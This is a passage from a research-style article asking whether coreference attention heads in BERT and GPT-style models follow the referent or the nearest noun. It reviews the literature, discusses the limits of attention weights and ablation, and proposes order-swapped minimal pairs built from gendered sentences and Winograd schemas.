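# Do attention heads follow the referent or the nearest noun? Order-swapped minimal pairs in coreference resolution

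## Coreference, attention heads and the two explanations

Coreference is the relation between two stretches of text that refer to the same person or thing. In "The boy greeted the girl. He smiled", the words "the boy" and "he" corefer. Coreference resolution is the task of working out which expressions in a text corefer, and machine translation, question answering and dialogue systems depend on it. Large language models do it without any component designed for it. Attention heads, small components that copy information from one word to another, seem to do some of the work. When a model processes a pronoun, certain heads put most of their weight on the noun the pronoun refers to. These heads may be resolving the pronoun, but a head that merely favours the nearest noun would often produce the same pattern.

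### Mentions, antecedents and referents

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives the usual vocabulary. A mention is a stretch of text that refers to a person or thing, called the referent. An antecedent is an earlier mention with the same referent as a later one. In the example, "the boy", "the girl" and "he" are mentions, "the boy" is the antecedent of "he", and the boy himself is the referent. "The girl" is a distractor, a competing mention that is not the antecedent. A head can put weight only on text, so "following the referent" is shorthand for putting weight on the mention that refers to it.

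Gender settles this case, but English pronouns carry little information. They mark person and number, and only the third-person singular marks gender. In Jurafsky and Martin's "John telephoned Bill. He lost the laptop", "he" could refer to either man. Readers typically take it to be John, but if "criticized" replaces "telephoned", they typically take it to be Bill. Number agreement is also loose, since "they" can refer to a company or a single person. Winograd schemas, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, are harder still because the choice depends on knowledge of the world. In "The city council denied the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the council. If "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators.

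When the text doesn't settle what a pronoun refers to, human readers still have preferences. They tend to choose the grammatical subject. In "Ada talked with Eva. She...", an example from *Large Language Models Are Partially Primed in Pronoun Interpretation* (Lam, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), readers lean towards Ada. They also lean towards whoever was mentioned first, but in English that is usually the subject, so the two preferences are hard to separate. A preference for recent mentions works against these. If the doctor finds one map and Jim then finds another, a following "it" more likely means Jim's. Meaning can override all of these preferences. When Ada sends a letter to Eva, readers prefer Eva, the recipient, for the next "she", although Ada is the subject and is mentioned first.

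### What an attention head computes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind BERT, GPT-2 and later large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a vector, a list of numbers that every layer revises. The attention heads in each layer move information between tokens, while the rest of the layer works on one token at a time.

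For every token, a head computes three further vectors by multiplying the token's current vector by three learned matrices. These are the query *q*, the key *k* and the value *v*. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, and the output *o* that the head then computes for token *i*, are:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})} \qquad\qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

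The dot product of query and key is a matching score. Dividing it by the square root of *d*, the length of these vectors, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax then exponentiates each scaled score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to one. Suppose the query token, the token whose attention a researcher reads, is "he", and the only tokens available are "boy", "girl" and "greeted". If their scaled scores are 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds up the results. Because the weights sum to one, the weight on "boy" can fall when the score for "girl" or a full stop rises, even if the score for "boy" stays the same.

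Models differ in which tokens each token can attend to. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT, a transformer, to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides, so each token can attend to tokens before and after it. The base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. GPT-style models predict the next word, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Researchers often call BERT-style models encoders and GPT-style models decoders. GPT-2, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo are all decoders.

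In the council sentence, the deciding word, "feared" or "advocated", comes after "they". A BERT head can still attend differently from "they" in the two versions. In a GPT-style model, the text up to and including "they" is identical in both versions, so every head's attention from "they" is identical too, whatever the model goes on to output. Researchers studying such a model must therefore read attention from a later token, often the last one of the prompt, or put the deciding word before the pronoun, as "telephoned" and "criticized" are in the John and Bill pair.

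The formula doesn't depend on the tokens' positions, so the model has to get that information elsewhere. BERT and GPT-2 add a learned position vector to each token's vector at the input. Newer models mostly use rotary encoding, which *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) describes as the predominant method. Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by angles that grow with the token's position, at a range of frequencies. The matching score then depends on the content of the two tokens and the distance between them.

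Rotary encoding need not make attention fade with distance, although many believe it does. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proved that for any query and any chosen distance, there is a key for which attention peaks at exactly that distance. With random queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance. A head may therefore learn to prefer nearby nouns or may not, and we can only find out by measuring it.

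### The two explanations

Suppose a query token follows two candidate nouns, its antecedent and a distractor. On the referent explanation, the head gives more weight to the antecedent, even when the distractor is nearer. On the distance explanation, the head gives more weight to the nearer noun, even when that noun is the distractor.

Both explanations have some initial plausibility. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found four BERT heads that on average put more than half their attention on the previous token, and five that did so on the next token. Barbero and colleagues likewise found heads in Gemma 7B with purely positional patterns. So some heads learn to attend by position alone. But Clark and colleagues also found that BERT's head 5-4 often attends from a mention to its antecedent.

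A preference for the nearest noun is more complicated than a preference for the previous token. The head has to distinguish nouns from verbs and articles before it can select the nearest noun, so even the distance explanation requires some sensitivity to content. The dispute is over how the head chooses between two nouns that could both be the antecedent.

Ordinary text often fails to separate the two explanations, because writers tend to use a pronoun soon after naming its referent. Jurafsky and Martin note that pronouns usually refer to something introduced no more than one or two sentences back. When the antecedent is also the nearest noun, both explanations predict the same weights. A single sentence with a more distant antecedent is not enough to show that a head follows the referent. In "The boy greeted the girl. He smiled", a high weight on "boy" rules out recency for that sentence,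 but a head that always favours the first noun would produce it as well. Comparing the sentence with a partner in which the nouns have changed places shows whether the head is simply favouring the first noun.

Both explanations can be partly true. Content and distance both affect the same matching score, so a head might attend strongly to the antecedent when it is close and weakly when it is far. For such a head, the useful result is how much each factor contributes.

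### Four things a head might follow

The partner sentence is "The girl greeted the boy. He smiled". If the weight from "he" falls on "boy" in both versions, it follows the noun rather than its position, so neither recency nor a preference for the first noun can explain it. People often call such a head semantic, but the word can mean at least four different things.

The head may follow the word itself. "He" and "boy" often occur together in training text, and the query for "he" may match the key for "boy". Such a head could fail on an unfamiliar name. There is some reason to take this possibility seriously. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of research on BERT, cites a finding that replacing the names in a coreference task changed 85% of the model's predictions. Replacing names should have little effect on a system that tracks people independently of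 their names, but the figure describes BERT's predictions rather than the behavior of any particular head.

The head may instead follow a feature such as gender or number. A head that follows gender would work for "nephew" and "king" as well as "boy", but it could not distinguish John from Bill.

A third possibility is that a head follows grammatical role, for example by attending to whichever noun is the subject. How such a head appears to behave depends on the kind of swap. In a pair from Jurafsky and Martin, "Billy Bones went to the bar with Jim Hawkins" and "he" then calls for rum. Readers take "he" to be Billy, and when the names are exchanged they take it to be Jim, because they choose the subject, which comes first in both versions. A head that followed the subject would make the same choices and look positional. If whole sentences change places instead, each noun keeps its role, and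 the same head would appear to follow content.

Last, the head may follow an entity inferred from the situation, as in the council sentence. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" doesn't change the nouns, their features or their roles, so any shift in attention weight must come from the verb. This sense is closest to what people mean by understanding a pronoun, but it is also the hardest to establish, because a simple association between "demonstrators" and "advocated" could also shift the weight.

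An attention weight that moves with the noun after a swap shows that the head is sensitive to content, but not which kind of content.

### Attention weights and causal tests

There is a further gap between where a head's weight goes and what the model uses. The second half of the attention formula shows one reason for it. A head's output is a sum of weighted value vectors, and *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) pointed out that weights alone leave out the size of what they multiply. A weight of 0.6 on a value of length 1 adds less than a weight of 0.2 on a value of length 4. Direction counts as well, because values can cancel one another. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combined all three factors into one measure:

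$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

Here *ṽ* is the value after the head's output matrix has transformed it, and *o* is the attention output at that token. The researchers removed the tokens that each of four measures ranked as most or least important and recorded how much the predictions of four language models worsened. Raw attention weight was the worst of the four measures at ranking tokens by importance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token of the text received a large share of attention but contributed very little.

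BERT shows a similar pattern. Clark and colleagues found that more than half the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to a marker that separates segments of text, but that changing this attention barely affects the output. They suggest that a head attends to the marker when the head's function does not apply.

An older debate concerned whether attention explains predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, which preceded transformers. For a negative film review, they constructed an attention pattern that fell on entirely different words from the original and left the prediction practically unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that these artificial patterns did badly on a further diagnostic test. Serrano and Smith (2019), in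 *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached an intermediate conclusion, that attention "noisily predicts" importance. That seems a fair reading for coreference heads too. A high weight is a good reason to examine a head, and that examination has to intervene on the model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes the field moving in this direction for much the same reasons.

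Researchers often use two interventions, ablation and activation patching. Ablation switches a component off, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts, and measures what gets worse. Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, copies an internal activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and token with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

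Neither method is foolproof. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that some models have backup heads that take over when the usual head fails, so ablation understates what the usual head does. The direction of a patch also determines what it tests. Copying activations from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary.

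Ablation can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a head whose removal hurts pronoun resolution may matter to the model generally and have no special part in coreference. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, picked the five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal most hurt a word-copying task. On fresh examples, removing them did far more damage than removing random heads. But a comparison with an arithmetic task gave only weak evidence that the damage was specific to copying, and that evidence was weaker still in a larger rerun.

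What patching can show depends on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary", the second name. If only the giver is changed to Mary, the answer becomes "John", the first name. Both the name and its position have changed, so a patch between these prompts cannot distinguish a component that carries a name from one that carries a position. If the two names are instead swapped throughout the original prompt, the answer is again "John", but John is now the second name. The answer's position is then the same in both prompts, so an effect on the answer suggests that the patched component carries the name.

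## The BERT attention head that finds antecedents

Clark and colleagues found head 5-4 by scoring all 144 heads of BERT-base on text in which annotators had marked the coreferring mentions. On the same text, the head did far better than a rule that always picks the nearest mention, but slightly worse than a rule that looks for matching words, then for matching gender and number, and settles ties by distance. The head could be doing something similar to the second rule, without following the referent in any deeper sense.

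### How to score a head on a corpus

The text came from CoNLL-2012, a dataset built on the OntoNotes corpus, and the researchers cut each document to 128 tokens to save memory. For every mention with an antecedent, they took its main word, such as "boy" in "the little boy", and checked which other word received the most attention from it. The head was correct if that word was the main word of an antecedent. This procedure involves no training, and BERT had learned only from unlabelled text, so a head that scores well acquired its pattern without coreference labels.

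BERT splits about 8% of words into several tokens, so the researchers had to merge these pieces before they could compare words. They added up the attention weights going to the pieces of a split word and averaged the weights coming from them. For example, if the weights from "he" to the two halves of a surname are 0.2 and 0.1, the weight from "he" to the surname is 0.3. If the weights from the two halves to "he" are 0.2 and 0.6, the weight from the surname to "he" is 0.4. After merging, the weights from each word still sum to one.

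A mention can have several antecedents, and attending to any of them counts as correct. In "Ada sat down. She was tired, and she fell asleep", attending from the second "she" to the first counts as correct, even though it links neither pronoun to Ada. On the other hand, the head must pick from all the words in the passage, while the rules pick only from the marked mentions.

The score also doesn't depend on the size of the attention weight. A head scores the same for putting a weight of 0.9 on the antecedent as for putting 0.05 there, as long as no other word gets more.

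### What the baselines rule out

The table gives the percentage of mentions for which each method found an antecedent.

| Method | All mentions | Pronouns | Proper names | Other noun phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mention | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Nearest mention with the same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Four-step rule system | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| Head 5-4 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |

The rule system looks first for a mention with exactly the same words, then for one with the same main word, then for one that agrees in number, gender and person, and finally for any mention. It stops at the first step that yields candidates and takes the nearest one. A trained neural coreference system scored 83%, but this figure is only roughly comparable because that system was tested on full documents and detected mentions differently.

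Recency alone cannot explain these results. Head 5-4 found a correct antecedent for about 64% of pronouns, and the nearest-mention rule did so for about 29%. Even if the head was right every time the rule was, the head was right and the rule was wrong for at least 35% of all pronouns. Choosing the nearest identical word, such as the last "he" for each new "he", works for nearly half of the pronouns in this dataset. By the same arithmetic, the head was right and this strategy was wrong for at least 17% of all pronouns, so the head is doing more than matching identical words.

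The four-step system was more accurate than the head in every column, so it may have been right about every mention that the head got right, yet it has no information about who did what. For "The boy greeted the girl. He smiled", it finds no matching words, moves on to gender and picks "the boy", as it would with the nouns in either order. For "John telephoned Bill. He lost the laptop", both names agree with "he", so it picks Bill, the nearer one, while readers typically choose John. A head that worked the same way would seem to follow the referent in the first example and the nearest noun in the second. An average over thousands of mentions mixes both kinds of case, so it cannot distinguish referent tracking from feature matching with recency as a tie-breaker.

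Two later surveys slightly overstate the head's performance. Rogers and colleagues and *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) both describe it as on par with a rule-based system. Clark and colleagues wrote only that it came close, and in the table it is two to six points behind. The gap is smallest for noun phrases other than names, where the researchers suggest that the head can match synonyms as well as identical words. Matching synonyms would require sensitivity to the meaning of individual words, but not a record of which person or thing each phrase refers to.

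### Pronouns with two matching names

A fairer corpus test would use passages in which word matching and gender don't help. Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018), in *Mind the GAP*, had already collected some. They point out that in OntoNotes, easy cases such as repeated names greatly outnumber ambiguous pronouns. Their corpus, GAP, has 8,908 pronoun-name pairs from Wikipedia. Each passage contains two different names of the same gender and a pronoun that could refer to either. The first and second names are correct about equally often, so a model gains no advantage by always choosing the first or always choosing the second.

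The researchers tested the 48 encoder heads of a transformer trained to translate English into German. For each head, they chose whichever name attended more strongly to the pronoun. Clark and colleagues measured attention in the opposite direction. With only the two names to choose from, the best head scored 58.1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 49.1 for choosing the nearer name and 49.0 for choosing at random. In a harder version, where the system had to find the candidate names itself, the same head scored 55.0 and an established rule-based system scored 50.5. However, coreference systems of this kind lose points on GAP partly because they often leave a pronoun unresolved.

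So at least one head in this model carries some information beyond gender and distance. The advantage is small, however, and grammar may account for it. A rule that picks the closest name with the same grammatical role as the pronoun scored 69.2 in the two-name version. Webster and colleagues emphasise that the head and this rule succeed on different examples, but their counts give limited support for that. The rule failed on 29.7% of examples. The head was right on a little under half of those failures (13.4% of all examples), which is about what choosing randomly between two names would achieve.

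### Choosing the best of 144 heads

Head 5-4 is known in the literature because it scored highest of 144 heads. The best of many scores tends to be partly luck, so a researcher should choose the head on one set of documents and report its accuracy on another. Clark and colleagues don't say which part of CoNLL-2012 they used to choose the head, and they don't mention a separate test set. Their public code, *attention analysis*, covers the general and syntactic analyses, but its description still lists the coreference code as coming "soon". Webster and colleagues appear to have chosen their best head on the same passages they used to score it.

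Picking the best-scoring of 144 heads can overstate that head's accuracy through luck. If all 144 had a true accuracy of 65% and were scored on 1,000 mentions, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the best of 144 independent scores would on average be about four points too high. The effect would be smaller with more mentions or with heads that really differ in accuracy. Luck on this scale cannot explain the head's 38-point lead over the nearest-mention rule. It could matter for the comparison with the four-step system, which the head trails by only four points, because the head's true accuracy may be lower than its score and the gap therefore wider.

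Huang used a safer procedure to study word copying in GPT-2 small, picking five heads on 100 examples and testing them on another 100. The study then compared these heads with 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets from the same layers. The ranking of all 144 heads hardly changed between the two halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974. If rankings of coreference heads are as stable, head 5-4 would probably rank near the top on new documents too. But copying is a much more uniform task than coreference, and Huang ranked heads by the effect of removing them rather than by their attention.

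Testing on new documents also does not correct a bias in how the head is selected. Where repeated names and pronouns are common, choosing the most accurate head favours heads that match words. Such a head would do just as well on new documents from the same corpus, because the same shortcut works there. To find a head that follows referents, researchers have to select and test heads on text where such shortcuts fail.

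Accuracy also does not show that BERT uses the head. Clark and colleagues aimed to find out what information BERT had learned rather than explain its predictions, and they did not ablate or patch head 5-4. Later work on other models has started from interventions. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026), for example, used activation patching to locate "Pronoun Selection" heads in a large language model, then found that they attend to antecedents.

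### Positional heads and idle attention

Before testing coreference, Clark and colleagues looked for simpler attention patterns in 1,000 Wikipedia passages. The heads that put most of their attention on the previous or next token are mainly in the earlier layers. None of these heads could have reached 65% on coreference, because an antecedent is rarely the adjacent word. But grammatically related words are often adjacent, so a purely positional head can look like a grammatical one.

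To test whether a head was only tracking distance, the researchers compared it with a baseline that always chose the word at the best fixed distance, such as the next word. For nouns that modify other nouns, as in "coffee cup", the best head scored 70.4% and the baseline scored 70.2%, so the head's accuracy is not evidence of grammatical knowledge. For direct objects, head 8-10 found the verb 86.8% of the time, against 40.0% for the baseline. The coreference test lacked an equally close baseline for distance. A fair one would choose the nearest mention of the right gender and number, but the four-step system includes that rule only as its third step.

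Much of BERT's attention goes to the separator, the marker between segments of text. The separator appears twice in a 128-token passage, so it would get only about one sixty-fourth of the attention if attention were spread evenly. In the middle layers it gets far more. Clark and colleagues preferred the explanation that heads attend to the separator when idle, which they called a "no-op". Head 8-10 fits this explanation, since direct objects attend to their verbs while words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues also considered whether the separator collects a summary of the passage for other heads to read. If it did, attention from the separator should spread widely over the text, but more than 90% of it stays on the two separators.

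The measurements in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, on Wikipedia data released by Clark and colleagues, support the no-op reading. The more weight a separator received, the shorter its transformed value vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary words. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains that attending mainly to tokens with such short vectors leaves a model's representations almost unchanged.

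This affects how to read head 5-4's score, because Clark and colleagues excluded the special markers when they identified the most-attended word. They report that this makes little difference for most heads, but give no separate figure for head 5-4. If a pronoun puts 0.85 of its attention on the separator, 0.06 on its antecedent and 0.04 on a distractor, the head counts as correct although it is mostly idle. Rogers and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from attention between words alone if the special markers turn out to matter. Reporting the weights on the antecedent, the distractor and the markers would avoid the problem.

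### Distance in bridging references

Head 5-4's score is averaged over antecedents at all distances, so it doesn't show whether the head does worse when the antecedent is far away. *Probing for Bridging Inference in Transformer Language Models* (Pandit and Hou, 2021) separates its results by distance, but for bridging, a relation close to coreference in which a phrase depends on an earlier one without referring to the same thing. After a mention of Poland, for example, "the economy" means Poland's economy. Matching words or gender helps little in finding such an antecedent.

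They used 622 bridging references from ISNotes, a corpus of news articles, and a BERT model of the same size. For each head, they measured the attention from the main word of the bridging phrase to the main word of its antecedent, relative to the phrase's attention to the other words. They mapped the 144 heads separately for antecedents in the same sentence, one sentence back, two back, three to five back and six to ten back. The link between phrase and antecedent weakened as distance grew, and in the lower layers it disappeared. Six heads attended to the antecedent fairly consistently at all distances, one in layer 5 (not head 5-4) and the others in layers 9, 11 and 12.

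The decline looks like a recency effect, but other things changed along with distance. A more distant antecedent usually has more nouns between it and the phrase, and they all share the same total attention weight. The pairs also differ in kind. Pandit and Hou found that the six heads did well on closely associated words, such as "house" and "basement", and badly on distant pairs that require knowledge of the context. They also ran one version with the intervening sentences removed, and the upper layers again showed the strongest links. But testing the effect of distance itself would require moving the same antecedent nearer or further away.

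The six heads were modestly accurate at finding antecedents. Adding up their weights and choosing the highest-scoring candidate gave the right answer for 20.15% of 531 references, which had an average of 22 candidates each. Random choice would be right roughly 5% of the time. The 20.15% may be slightly high because the researchers had picked the heads on the same corpus. BERT as a whole did better. It was right 31.64% of the time when the researchers added "of" and a blank after the phrase, as in "the economy of ___", and had it score each candidate for the blank.

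They also broke down the results of the fill-in test by distance, this time with all earlier mentions as candidates. Accuracy was 26.92% for antecedents in the same sentence, 20.58% for one sentence back and 17.30% for two. It fell to 10.98% beyond that, but BERT's input no longer contained those antecedents, so this last drop is weak evidence about the effect of distance. Antecedents in the article's opening sentence were the easiest, at 38.65%, although many must have been far away. News articles tend to introduce their main subject at the start, so an antecedent's importance to the article evidently mattered more than its distance.

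### Referential information in hidden vectors

Attention weights show which words a head attends to, but a model might also store information about the people mentioned in a text in the vectors it builds for each word. Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda (2020), in *Probing for Referential Information in Language Models*, tested this with probes, small networks trained to extract information from a model's vectors. They used TransformerXL, a transformer that predicts the next word, and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time and has no attention heads. Both were trained on the same Wikipedia text.

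One probe learned to give similar vectors to pronouns with the same referent, using pairs from anywhere in a document. Sorodoc and colleagues then compared pairs of identical pronouns at similar distances, such as two uses of "she". Pairs with the same referent were consistently more similar than pairs with different referents, and the difference was larger for the transformer. So the vectors contain something about the referent beyond the word and its position. But similarity fell so quickly with distance that two distant pronouns for one woman were on average less alike than two nearby pronouns for different women.

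Another probe had to find the antecedent. It compared each pronoun's vector with those of the 60 preceding tokens, and any token belonging to an antecedent counted as correct. The researchers trained the probe on only 4,949 pronouns, to limit how much it could learn by itself, and tested it on 45,665. It reached 75.9% with the transformer's vectors and 64.8% with the LSTM's. Choosing the nearest annotated mention scored 56.1%, and choosing the nearest token identical to the pronoun scored 61.3%.

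The nearest-mention rule did much better here than in Clark and colleagues' test, where it scored 29% on pronouns. Sorodoc and colleagues used only pronouns with an antecedent in the last 60 tokens and left out transcribed conversation. How strong a rival explanation recency is therefore depends heavily on the examples chosen, and a head's accuracy means little without a baseline on the same examples.

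The transformer's probe was less accurate when the window contained competing pronouns. It was right 81.8% of the time with none, 73.8% with at least one, and 48.6% when a competing pronoun had the same gender as the target. Much of the probe's success therefore came from agreement in gender and number, but not all of it. In the same-gender cases, only 15.7% of the pronouns in the window were correct on average, so picking one at random would have done far worse.

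Such cases made up only 4.8% of the test pronouns, and the researchers suggest that speakers avoid this kind of ambiguity. Ordinary text therefore has few examples that could show whether a head follows the referent or just picks the nearest noun with matching features. In those few, distance, grammatical role and wording all vary together. Researchers can avoid these problems by writing pairs of sentences in which two nouns fit the pronoun equally well and only the order of the nouns differs.

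## What each explanation predicts when the nouns are swapped

A noun-swap test is easiest to follow when gender determines the antecedent, because the right answer is clear. Combining two noun orders with two pronouns gives four prompts.

| Prompt | Antecedent | Nearer noun |
|---|---|---|
| The girl stood by the boy. She smiled. | girl | boy |
| The girl stood by the boy. He smiled. | boy | boy |
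| The boy stood by the girl. She smiled. | girl | girl |
| The boy stood by the girl. He smiled. | boy | girl |

A pure referent head would match the second column of the table, and a pure recency head would match the third. The two differ only on "The girl stood by the boy. She smiled" and "The boy stood by the girl. He smiled", where the antecedent is the noun further from the pronoun.

### Why one pair is not enough

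An order swap exchanges the two nouns and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. If a head attends more to the same noun in both orders, it is not simply attending to the nearer or the first noun. But when both prompts use "she", the head may be giving "girl" more weight than "boy" whatever the pronoun is. The swap can't rule this out, because "girl" is the right answer in both prompts.

A cue swap changes the word that determines the referent, here the pronoun, and keeps the nouns in the same order. If the attention weight moves from "girl" to "boy" when "she" becomes "he", a fixed preference for one noun or one position cannot explain the move. But if the head gives more weight to "boy" with both pronouns in "The girl stood by the boy", the cause could be a preference for the nearer noun or for the word "boy". Even when the weight moves, a cue swap alone does not measure how much the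 order matters. The four prompts together contain both swaps, so a researcher can estimate each influence separately.

### A score for the preference between two nouns

The score starts from the head's attention weights on the two nouns, read from the pronoun:

$$L = \log_2\frac{\alpha_{\text{girl}}}{\alpha_{\text{boy}}}$$

L is 0 when the weights are equal, 1 when "girl" gets twice the weight of "boy", and −3 when "boy" gets eight times the weight of "girl". Writing *z* for the scaled matching score between the pronoun and a token, and putting in the softmax formula, gives:

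$$L = \log_2\frac{\exp(z_{\text{girl}})\,/\sum_l \exp(z_l)}{\exp(z_{\text{boy}})\,/\sum_l \exp(z_l)} = \frac{z_{\text{girl}} - z_{\text{boy}}}{\ln 2}$$

Both weights have the same denominator, so it cancels. L is therefore the difference between the two nouns' raw scores, divided by ln 2, which only changes the units. If the score for a full stop or a separator rises, both nouns' weights shrink by the same factor and L stays the same.

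However, a mostly idle head can have the same L as an active one, so researchers still need to report the weights themselves. If the model splits a rare noun into several tokens, researchers add those tokens' weights together. The denominator still cancels, but L is then no longer a difference between just two scores.

In a GPT-style model, replacing "she" with "he" cannot affect the keys of the earlier nouns, so any shift in L comes from the pronoun's query. In BERT, the pronoun can also alter the nouns' keys.

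### Separating order from the pronoun

Let *o* be +1 if "girl" is the nearer noun and −1 if "boy" is. Let *r* be +1 if the pronoun is "she" and −1 if it is "he". Then

$$L = b + p\,o + s\,r + i\,o\,r$$

The four terms have these meanings:

- *b* is the preference for "girl" over "boy" that remains after averaging over both orders and both pronouns.
- *p* is the effect of position. It equals the average of log₂(nearer noun / farther noun) over the four prompts, so it is positive for a head that tends to favour the nearer noun and negative for one that tends to favour the first.
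- *s* is the effect of the pronoun. It equals the average of log₂(antecedent / distractor), so it is positive for a head that tends to favour the antecedent.
- *i* is the interaction, the extent to which the effect of order depends on the pronoun. The effect of order is *p* + *i* with "she" and *p* − *i* with "he".

A pure recency head has a positive *p* and zeros elsewhere, and a pure referent head has only a positive *s*. With *o* as the first sign and *r* as the second, the two main effects are:

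$$p = \frac{L_{++} + L_{+-} - L_{-+} - L_{--}}{4} \qquad\qquad s = \frac{L_{++} + L_{-+} - L_{+-} - L_{--}}{4}$$

The formula also shows why smaller tests are not enough. Two prompts that both use "she" give only the sums *b* + *s* and *p* + *i*, so a preference for the word "girl" cannot be distinguished from a response to the pronoun.

The formula has four unknowns and the four prompts give four values of L, so it fits any head perfectly, even one that behaves erratically. Only repeating the test with other nouns, such as "king" and "queen", can show whether a small *p* or *s* is noise. In these sentences the nearer noun is also mentioned second and is never the subject, so *p* reflects order of mention and grammatical role as well as nearness.

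### Two invented heads

The numbers below are invented to show how accuracy can mislead. A head is correct on a prompt if it gives the antecedent more weight than the distractor, so L should be positive with "she" and negative with "he".

| Prompt | *o* | *r* | L for head A | L for head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy stood by the girl. She smiled. | + | + | 3 | 3 |
| The girl stood by the boy. She smiled. | − | + | −1 | 1 |
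| The boy stood by the girl. He smiled. | + | − | 1 | −1 |
| The girl stood by the boy. He smiled. | − | − | −3 | −3 |

For head A, *p* = (3 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 2 and *s* = (3 − 1 − 1 + 3)/4 = 1, while *b* and *i* are zero. The head always gives more weight to the nearer noun, so it is right on two of the four prompts, no better than a head that ignores the pronoun. But its weights do depend on the pronoun. When "girl" is nearer, the ratio of the weight on "girl" to the weight on "boy" is 8:1 after "she" and 2:1 after "he". When "boy" is nearer, the ratio is 1:2 after "she" and 1:8 after "he". Changing the pronoun shifts the ratio fourfold in both orders, which is not enough to overcome the effect of order.

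Head B has the two effects the other way round, with *p* = 1 and *s* = 2. It gives the antecedent eight times the distractor's weight when the antecedent is nearer, but only twice the weight when it is further away. It is still right on all four prompts, so reporting only its 100% accuracy would wrongly suggest that order has no effect.

When *b* and *i* are zero and the effects *p* and *s* are positive, accuracy shows only which effect is larger. A head with *p* = 2 and *s* = 1.9 scores 50%, and a nearly identical head with *s* = 2.1 scores 100%. Researchers should therefore report the estimated effects alongside accuracy.

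### Winograd schemas

In the girl and boy prompts, *s* could come entirely from matching gender. Testing for anything more requires two nouns that fit the pronoun equally well, with something else in the text determining which one it refers to. Winograd schemas, such as the council and demonstrators sentence, have this form. Hector Levesque proposed them as an alternative to the Turing test (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*). In his best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase.

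The two sentences of a schema, called twins, differ in only one or two words. They contain the same two noun phrases and the same pronoun, but the pronoun naturally refers to a different noun phrase in each. Levesque's rules also exclude some shortcuts. They don't allow a sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills cannot be pregnant and women cannot be carcinogenic. They also rule out a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Both twins must sound natural to a human reader.

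Twins swap the cue, so the nearer noun is the right answer in one twin and the wrong answer in the other. A recency rule, which always picks the nearer noun, therefore gets exactly one of each pair right. The original plan was to test a system on one randomly chosen twin per schema, which gives that rule an expected score of 50%.

Good schemas are hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the standard collection, managed about three an hour. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* that the best entry in the only contest for solving them, held in 2016, scored 58% on 60 related pronoun problems. By November 2019, a language model with extra training on similar sentences had reached 90.1% on the standard set of 273.

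Twins keep the nouns in the same order, and changing that order can change which noun people take the pronoun to mean. Kocijan and colleagues give a passive version of the council sentence that begins "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council". When the reason given is that "they feared violence", readers generally take "they" to be the demonstrators, although in the active version they choose the council. Swapping clauses can have a similar effect. After "Ann has no children, but Barbara has two sons", readers take "her children" to be Barbara's. If the clause about Barbara comes first, they take "her" to mean Ann and then have to puzzle over the contradiction. A researcher who swaps the nouns therefore has to check that people still choose the answer marked as correct.

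### Switching the candidates

Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, created new versions of the Winograd sentences by swapping the two candidates. In one example, "Emma did not pass the ball to Janie" although "she" saw that her teammate was open. "She" refers to Emma, but when the names are swapped, it refers to Janie. Many sentences stop making sense when swapped, such as one that would have someone break both his crutches and walk with ankles. Three native English speakers judged each sentence, and the researchers kept the 131 that all three accepted.

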